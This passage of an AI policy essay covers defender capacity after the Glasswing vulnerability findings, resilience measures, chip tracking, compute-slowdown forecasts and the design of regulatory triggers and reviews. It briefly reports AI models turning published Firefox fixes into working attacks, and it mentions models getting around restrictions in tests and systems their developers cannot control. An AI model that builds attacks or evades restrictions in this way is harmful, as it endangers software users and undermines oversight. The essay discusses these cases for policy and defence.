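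Later counts look worse. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared 26,153 findings with Anthropic's public ledger in September and found only 202 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity's count had reached 217 by November. These numbers understate what the programme achieved, because the ledger evidently omits much of the partners' work. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in September, and Mozilla alone had repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Some findings were also false alarms or less serious than Claude had estimated. But nobody's figures suggest that defenders repaired more than a small part of what the model found in open-source software.

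A published fix can help attackers until users install it, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes.

The bottleneck for open-source software is people who can check a report, write a fix and get it onto users' machines. Businesses repairing their own code did much better, using a weaker Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Anthropic's security product. Funding open-source maintainers would probably do more good than another model that finds flaws.

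Whether defenders can win in the long run is still disputed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that they finally have a chance to win decisively, but Mozilla has a professional security team and can update its own browser. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, points out that a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's remark that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is mildly encouraging, though victims may take months to notice an attack and often can't tell which model the attacker used.

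### What to build beforehand

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so governments should also reduce the harm an AI capability would do at any given level of availability. The measures below reduce that harm, and they work the same way whether the attacker's model cost $200 million or nothing.

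Keeping software patched requires paid maintainers, automatic updates, and a short gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. Equipment that can't take updates, such as old hospital or factory machines, belongs on a separate network. Governments could start with software that many essential services share, because one fix protects all of them.

**Screening DNA orders** adds a check at a physical step. Someone building a virus from AI-written instructions still has to obtain genetic material, and many people would order it from a company. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't. Toner's other examples, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiled protective equipment and better disease monitoring, would still help if an attacker got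 past the check, and would also help in a natural pandemic.

**Incident response** is preparation for attacks that succeed. Hospitals, banks and power companies need backups that an intruder can't reach, a way to run essential services by hand for a few days, and regular drills. A government has to decide in advance which services to restore first and who can order a network disconnected.

Rules for deployers apply to organisations that use AI, whoever trained it. Regulators could require a bank that lets an AI agent move money to limit the accounts the agent can reach, keep logs, and get a person's approval for large transfers. Making the bank liable for damage would give it a reason to choose a safer model. Regulators can find a bank or a hospital much more easily than an anonymous developer. These rules won't stop a criminal, but they will limit accidents with cheap models that nobody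 has tested.

All of this costs money before there is a visible disaster to justify it. Most of these measures would be useful even without AI, and governments can reduce the risk of waste by starting with those.

### Few developers in an expensive world

If frontier training gets much more expensive, oversight gets easier in one respect, because fewer companies can afford to do it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects high costs to leave regulators with 5 to 10 very large companies. He also notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies each, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. His most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training in a joint project. He acknowledges that the case for it would be much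 weaker if better methods made training cheap.

The drawback of having fewer companies is that each becomes more powerful. If an army, a tax office and most hospitals rely on two developers, a government can't credibly threaten to shut either down. A joint public project leaves less power with private companies but concentrates more in the state, and fewer outsiders could check what the project does.

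A financial crisis could draw the state into frontier AI even if no one had planned for it. If investors refused to lend, a developer with huge computing contracts might ask the government for a rescue. The government has the most leverage before it pays, so it should write the terms in advance. These could include access for outside testers, a minimum amount of computing for safety research, and protection for directors whose job is to put safety first. If the government takes shares in the developer, it also has a reason to overlook problems that would lower their value, so the agency that holds the shares should be separate from the one that enforces safety rules.

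Safety research could shrink quickly in such a crisis, even if nobody singles it out. For example, a developer might spend $6 billion on inference and $4 billion on research, including $500 million on safety, and then have to cut $2 billion. Cutting inference would lose paying customers, so the whole cut would fall on research and halve it. Safety research would fall to $250 million if it were cut in the same proportion as other research, and probably further if executives favoured work that brings in revenue sooner. Outside funders of safety research may be losing money at the same time.

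### How much a computing slowdown would delay AI

Expensive computing also gives everyone more time, although how much is uncertain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the delay using METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 50 percent reliability, measured by how long a person would need. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model,

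growth of time horizon = k × (growth of C + s × growth of E)

Here C is the computation used for training, E is the computation used for experiments, and growth is measured on a logarithmic scale. The constant k is how strongly the time horizon responds to training computation, and s is how strongly improvement in methods responds to more experiments. If C and E both grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

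The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, which imply slower growth in computing from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The delay for the same tasks at 80 percent reliability is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If extra computation also brings diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

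As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families, as their model predicts, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

The model also applies to Shift, where training runs stop growing but experiments don't. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for s at OpenAI. With that value, if C stops growing and E keeps growing at its old rate, the time horizon grows about half as fast as before (0.95 ÷ 1.95), which is still rapid.

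The most important assumption is that the search for better methods is limited by computing for experiments, so AI systems doing the research couldn't speed it up much without more chips. This rules out the self-sustaining acceleration that happened in about half of Tadepalli's simulations. The model also fits events in 2026 poorly. METR found that AI development at Anthropic was speeding up while the company's spending on computing kept growing at its usual rate. The forecast delays are therefore better treated as a scenario in which AI-run research does little to speed up progress.

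If the assumption holds, a slowdown also lengthens the adaptation buffer. Halving the growth in experiments would cut a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency to about 2.4-fold. If chips kept improving at the usual rate, a group with $1 million would have to wait 52 months, instead of 30, to train a model that costs $205 million today. But expensive training would not contain abilities that have already spread, because models that people have downloaded would keep working.

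### Idle chips after a bust

A bust would end the extra time if it made existing chips cheap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used fewer than 4 million. Probably more than half of the total was outside the five leading developers and served cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that choose advertisements and videos.

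If 1 percent of those chips stood idle in well-connected clusters, they could carry out four or five runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Epoch AI's estimates are tentative, and it doesn't predict a bust. It expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share of the world's computing. In its example, two companies together start with 20 percent, expand their computing a third faster than the world total grows, and hold about 80 percent within five years. If that happened, a later bust would leave most idle chips in data centres built for those two companies, where governments could find them more easily.

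Where the chips go next matters more than the low rent. Lenders who seize them from a bankrupt company will want to sell them to the highest bidder. Thousands of chips could move from a few known data centres to small buyers in many countries, and Barnett thinks hardware is hard to track down again once it has spread. A temporary fall in prices could therefore do lasting damage to oversight, because those chips will still be in use when demand and rents recover.

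Governments can prepare for a sell-off of AI chips fairly cheaply. They could require lenders and bankruptcy courts to report large chip sales and check the buyers. They could also buy some of the idle chips for universities and testing bodies that can't afford them in a boom. That would keep those chips in known places and support safety research when other funders are cutting back. If governments rent chips instead, the contracts should be long enough to last through the next shortage.

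### Whether to act early or invest in resilience

Barnett wants governments to act while frontier training still takes large clusters and few factories make the chips. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments that wait for a clear signal could act too late. He recommends building location checks into new chips, steering small customers towards cloud services instead of chip purchases, and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities. These measures would let governments restrain AI development later, though they wouldn't stop it themselves.

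In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour resilience over restricting access to AI. They argue that restrictions delay access by a few months at most, because rivals can soon match the frontier and AI has no physical ingredient as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. Keeping restrictions effective would require increasing control over what people may publish and build. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could then make the restrictions useless, and the damage would be greatest in a country that had neglected its defences.

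Advocates of resilience have the stronger case on misuse in Collapse, but their plan depends on getting legislatures, agencies and thousands of organisations to spend money and work together, which they admit governments do badly. By contrast, the executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own. Glasswing also suggests that even five months with the best available tool achieves little where organisations lack the staff to use the results.

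The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest step, and they think government tests before release could give defenders useful time. Toner also supports short delays and thinks chip controls can help limit who can build the largest clusters. They disagree mainly about whether to prepare for a much stricter regime, and the right choice depends on which danger worries a government most. Better defences are the right priority against criminals with a cheap model, but they may not protect anyone from a system that its own developer can't control.

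Governments should put most of the money into resilience, since it helps in all four planning cases and takes the longest to build. They should also start tracking chips now, because each year of delay adds chips they will have to find later. Stricter powers over training can wait for stronger evidence, provided legislators first decide what evidence would justify using those powers and when they would expire.

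## Testing a design and revising it on schedule

Legislators who hold back stricter powers until the evidence is stronger have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough. A funder that plans to sell shares before a crash, or a company that promises to review its safeguards when costs fall, must do the same. People who plan flood defences and air-quality rules have worked on this problem for decades. Some of their methods compare designs before anybody adopts one, and others keep an adopted design up to date.

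### Minimax regret and robust decision making

As a formula, the regret of a design in a given case is:

regret = result of the best design in that case − result of this design

Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the design whose largest regret is smallest, and it needs no probabilities. An older rule, from Abraham Wald, selects the design with the best worst result. If every design does terribly in one case, small differences in that case decide the choice under Wald's rule, and results in the other cases don't count. Minimax regret avoids this because regret doesn't include losses that no design could have prevented.

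Under minimax regret, adding a new design to the list can raise the regret of all the others. A planner can keep one extreme case from deciding the result by setting an acceptable level of regret and choosing the design that stays below it in the most cases.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed these ideas into a method called robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that the search for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems like climate change. The method starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. They then revise the plan and test it again.

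An early study compared ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly clean technology would get cheaper, and the researchers selected 1,611 varied futures consistent with past data. A carbon tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies did best. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax alone in the first case and much better in the second. The researchers then used a computer to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

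Building a model like that is often the main expense, and a small institution can't afford it. It can still find the largest weaknesses in its design with four cases and a spreadsheet.

### A testing body's budget

Suppose a government is setting up a body to test AI models and doesn't know which of the four planning cases it will face. All the figures here are invented. Testing costs $20 million a year in Trend. It costs $50 million in Rise, because computing is expensive, and $30 million in Collapse, because there are many more models. It costs $80 million in Shift, because models can use so much inference that each test takes far longer.

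The government could pay a fixed grant of $20 million, charge developers a levy of 0.03 percent of their computing spending, or do both. The levy would apply only to developers large enough to fall under the law.

| | Trend | Rise | Collapse | Shift | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $20m | $50m | $30m | $80m | |
| Covered developers' computing | $100bn | $200bn | $20bn | $300bn | |
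| Income from grant | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m | |
| Share of cost covered | 100% | 40% | 67% | 25% | $60m (Shift) |
| Income from levy | $30m | $60m | $6m | $90m | |
| Share of cost covered | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% | $24m (Collapse) |
| Income from both | $50m | $80m | $26m | $110m | |
| Share of cost covered | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% | $4m (Collapse) |

The grant's largest shortfall is $60 million and the levy's is $24 million, so the levy looks much safer. But the grant looks safer in percentages, because it leaves at most 75 percent of the cost uncovered and the levy leaves up to 80 percent. Dollars are the better measure if each missing test adds about the same risk, while percentages are better if a body that can do only a fifth of its work loses its staff and has to close.

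If only shortfalls count, the combined rule does at least as well as the others in every case, so its regret is always zero. It still falls $4 million short in the Collapse case. Regret only compares the designs on the list, so a planner should also check whether the best of them is good enough.

The table also shows that the levy falls short whenever testing costs more than 0.03 percent of covered developers' spending. This happens in Collapse because the new developers need testing but are too small to pay.

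A government choosing between the grant and the levy can work out how likely Collapse must be for the grant to have the smaller average shortfall. If Rise and Shift are equally likely, Collapse must be more than six times as likely as either of them. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree on whether Collapse is that likely.

The combined rule collects $30 million more than the body needs in Trend, Rise and Shift, compared with $10 million more for the levy alone. If this extra money does harm, for example because it is spent on pointless tests, the regret should include that harm too. The combined rule then has a lower maximum regret than the levy as long as a surplus dollar does less than two-thirds as much harm as a missing one.

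The body could first use its surplus to fill a reserve of $24 million, enough to cover a full year in Collapse even if the government failed to pay its grant. One year's surplus in Trend would fill it. After that, the body would return any surplus to developers in proportion to what they had paid. An outside auditor should estimate how much testing costs, since a body that can keep unspent money has little reason to admit it needs less.

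The reserve also helps if Rise is followed by cheap chips. A full reserve would cover the combined rule's $4 million annual gap for six years. A body funded only by the levy would save $10 million for each year in Rise, enough to cover five months of its $24 million annual gap in Collapse.

In a cheaper version, the government would pay its grant only when the levy falls short. Coverage would be the same, and the surplus would fall to $10 million. But the government would have to find the money in a bad year, when its tax revenue may also be down. A standing grant is probably worth the extra cost.

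### Adaptive pathways

The combined rule works until covered developers' spending gets too low. Dutch water planners use the term "adaptation tipping point" for the conditions under which an action no longer meets its goal. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, built a planning method around these points. For each possible action, planners estimate a "sell-by date", when the action will stop working, in different futures. They then draw a map, similar to a metro map, that shows which actions can follow when one stops working and which early choices would rule out later ones.

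The method was tested on the Rhine delta, where the Netherlands has to prevent floods and store enough fresh water for dry summers. The existing plan was likely to be adequate for about 30 years, and improvements could add about 10 more. After that, the country could let the water level of its largest lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or hold the level steady with much larger pumps. It didn't have to choose yet, but it had to avoid building anything that would rule out either option.

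Suppose the testing body's next action on the map is to raise the levy from 0.03 to 0.05 percent. In Collapse, this would bring in $10 million instead of $6 million and close the gap exactly. If testing costs $30 million, the 0.03 percent rate is too low once covered spending falls below $33 billion.

The government can't wait until then, because changing the rate takes time. Suppose spending falls by a steady percentage each month, from $100 billion to $20 billion over two years. It passes $33 billion after about 16 months. If a new law takes nine months, legislators have to start by month seven, when spending is still $61 billion. If the accounts arrive three months late, the latest figure they have is $75 billion. They would have to act on a fall of only 25%, which could easily be an ordinary downturn.

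If the legislature approves the higher rate in advance and an agency can apply it within a month, the warning level drops to $44 billion, which makes a false alarm much less likely. Deciding on the response beforehand improves accuracy as well as speed, because officials can wait for clearer evidence.

The Dutch planners had decades to adapt, but a compute threshold can become badly outdated in little more than a year. A pathway is useful only if each step takes less time than the warning allows, so most steps have to be prepared in advance.

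### Whether planned reviews happen

Many laws include a promise of review instead of a prepared response. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examines how such promises have worked out in the United States. The paper uses "planned adaptation" for programmes that both commit in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

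The researchers found 32 reported initiatives to revise existing rules, and only five qualified. They ruled out more than half because they couldn't confirm that the initiatives had happened or because the initiatives had changed only minor matters such as paperwork. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any had been kept. Other programmes changed rules without collecting new evidence, or collected evidence and changed nothing. The US road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule it had adjusted as a result.

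Five out of 32 is an unreliable estimate of the success rate. The search was informal, and some reviews may have taken place without being documented, but the researchers also asked lawyers and officials for good examples, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

The most developed of the five programmes sets US air quality standards. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the health evidence on six pollutants every five years, starting in 1980. The EPA often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Even so, it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

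The EPA also changed what it measured for soot and dust. The original standard covered all airborne particles, but research showed that small ones were the most harmful, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at these reviews. An AI law may need a similar change if training computation stops being a useful measure, and a review that can only adjust the FLOP threshold couldn't make that change.

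The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and the aviation regulator decides what to change. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The board has made more than 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule.

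Funding also mattered. A panel of scientists used to update US nutrition guidelines about every five years, but it lost its core funding in 1995 and now has to find sponsors for each review.

In the cases McCray and colleagues traced, none of the regulators had asked for planned adaptation. Congress or another outside body had imposed or proposed it. Some officials told the researchers that writing new rules already used up their budgets. The researchers also suspect that companies prefer a bad rule to one that keeps changing.

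California's SB 53 meets only half of this standard. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but its yearly review can only recommend changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that Congress shouldn't copy this approach. California passes hundreds of bills a year and will probably update the law if it needs to, whereas Congress can take years to make a change even when most people agree on it.

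### Choosing a trigger

A trigger avoids some of this delay by settling the response in advance. It has five parts: a quantity that somebody can measure, a source that the regulated company doesn't control, a value, a deadline, and a default that takes effect if nobody acts. These are possible triggers for the five kinds of institution:

| Institution | Quantity and source | Value | Deadline | Default |
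|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | FLOP needed to match a fixed reference model, estimated by a public testing body | Falls to a third of its level at the last change | 90 days | Threshold falls to a third |
| Company safety commitment | Safety chip-hours for every ten spent on capability research, from an outside auditor | Below one for a quarter | End of next quarter | No new large training run until the ratio recovers |
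| Trust that elects directors | Empty board seats, from public filings | One seat empty | 60 days | The trust's other directors cast its vote |
| Safety funder | Cash as a share of promised grants, from an auditor | Below 100% | 30 days | The fund's bank sells shares |
| Testing body | Covered developers' computing spending, from audited accounts and chip suppliers' sales | Below $44 billion | One month | Levy rises to 0.05% |

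*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) lists what makes an indicator useful. It must be measurable, give warnings early enough, and seldom give false ones. Decision makers must also find it convincing, and it must fit the way their organisation makes decisions.

The earliest indicators are often not the most persuasive. Sea level gives an earlier warning than flood damage, because many other things affect damage, but damage is more likely to persuade a minister. For AI, the early indicator is the computation needed to match a reference model, and the more persuasive one is a successful attack by a criminal with a cheap model. An institution should track both and use the early one to start preparations.

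It is also better to count frequent events than rare ones. The Dutch storm barriers seldom close, so the planners proposed also counting the alarms that warn of a possible closure. A regulator could count every time a model gets around a restriction in a test, instead of waiting for a model to hurt somebody.

The Dutch also have a group of ten experts who watch for changes the indicators might miss. One of the group's first warnings, about faster sea-level rise, led to more research but no change to the plan. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a scientific panel alert regulators to a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below every numerical threshold, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

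The same report, which Governor Newsom requested in 2024, explains that the source of a measurement matters because a rule may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it applies to them, as under an earlier AI policy in New York. The researchers also want lawmakers to be able to replace a measure, as the EPA did with its measure of soot.

### How triggers fail

**Companies can game the measure.** A developer that pays a levy on computing could move some of its spending to an affiliate or report it as something else. An institution can counter this by using two independent measures, such as the developer's accounts and its suppliers' sales, and acting if either passes the threshold. This costs more than using one measure and causes more false alarms. If each measure gives a false alarm in 10 percent of years, independently of the other, at least one will do so in 19 percent.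 Requiring both to pass the threshold would cut that to 1 percent, but a company could then avoid action by manipulating only one.

**Data can arrive too late.** If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a six-month-old figure is 2.4 times too high. Regulators can require quick provisional figures and correct them later. With accounts one month old instead of three, the testing body could set its warning level at $38 billion instead of $44 billion. But some early figures will be wrong, and developers who paid too much will want refunds.

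When the EPA missed its deadlines, outsiders could sue. A default that takes effect when an agency misses a deadline is faster than a lawsuit, but it can do damage if the agency is late for a good reason. Letting the agency postpone the default once, for 60 days and with published reasons, would deal with most such cases.

**Each review of a rule can loosen it further.** Companies know exactly what a rule costs them and have staff to argue about it, while the people it protects usually don't know that it protects them. The EPA's record suggests that reviews don't have to work this way. Its scientific reviews were somewhat separate from the office that managed air pollution, and the agency both tightened and loosened standards. An AI law could make tightening the default and allow loosening only after an independent body publishes its reasons. Some rules will then stay too strict, which will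 hurt small developers most. An expiry date on each automatic tightening would limit the damage, though it would also give companies a date to focus their lobbying on.

**Rules can change too often to plan around.** At sixfold progress, the compute threshold in the table would fall about every seven months, and at sixtyfold about every three months. A developer could start a training run under one rule and finish it under another. McCray and colleagues point out that it can also seem unfair to enforce a rule that may soon disappear.

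One remedy is to apply the rule that was in force when a run began. Another is to limit how often and how far a threshold can change. If the regulator can lower it only once a year, and by no more than a factor of 3, developers can plan. But if progress is sixfold a year, the threshold falls behind by a factor of 2 every year, and if progress is sixtyfold, by a factor of 20. The limit should therefore have an emergency exception that requires approval from someone other than the regulator.

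A rule can also switch on and off repeatedly when a measure stays close to its trigger value. To prevent this, the levy could rise when covered spending falls below $44 billion and return to the old rate only after spending has stayed above $60 billion for two quarters. Developers would sometimes pay the higher rate for longer than necessary, but the body would refund most of the difference once its reserve was full.

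### Questions for judging an existing institution

- Which cost does the institution depend on, and what happens to the institution in Trend, Rise, Collapse and Shift?
- Would it survive a year of expensive computing followed by a glut of cheap chips?
- What number would show that its cost assumption had failed, and who publishes that number?
- How long would it take to change the rule after that, and how far could costs move in the meantime?
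- What happens if the deadline passes and nobody has acted?
- Can a review change what the rule measures, or only the number?
- Who can loosen the rule, and would they gain from doing so?
- Who pays for the reviews, and what happens if they stop?
- Has a review ever taken place on time, and has one ever made the rule stricter?
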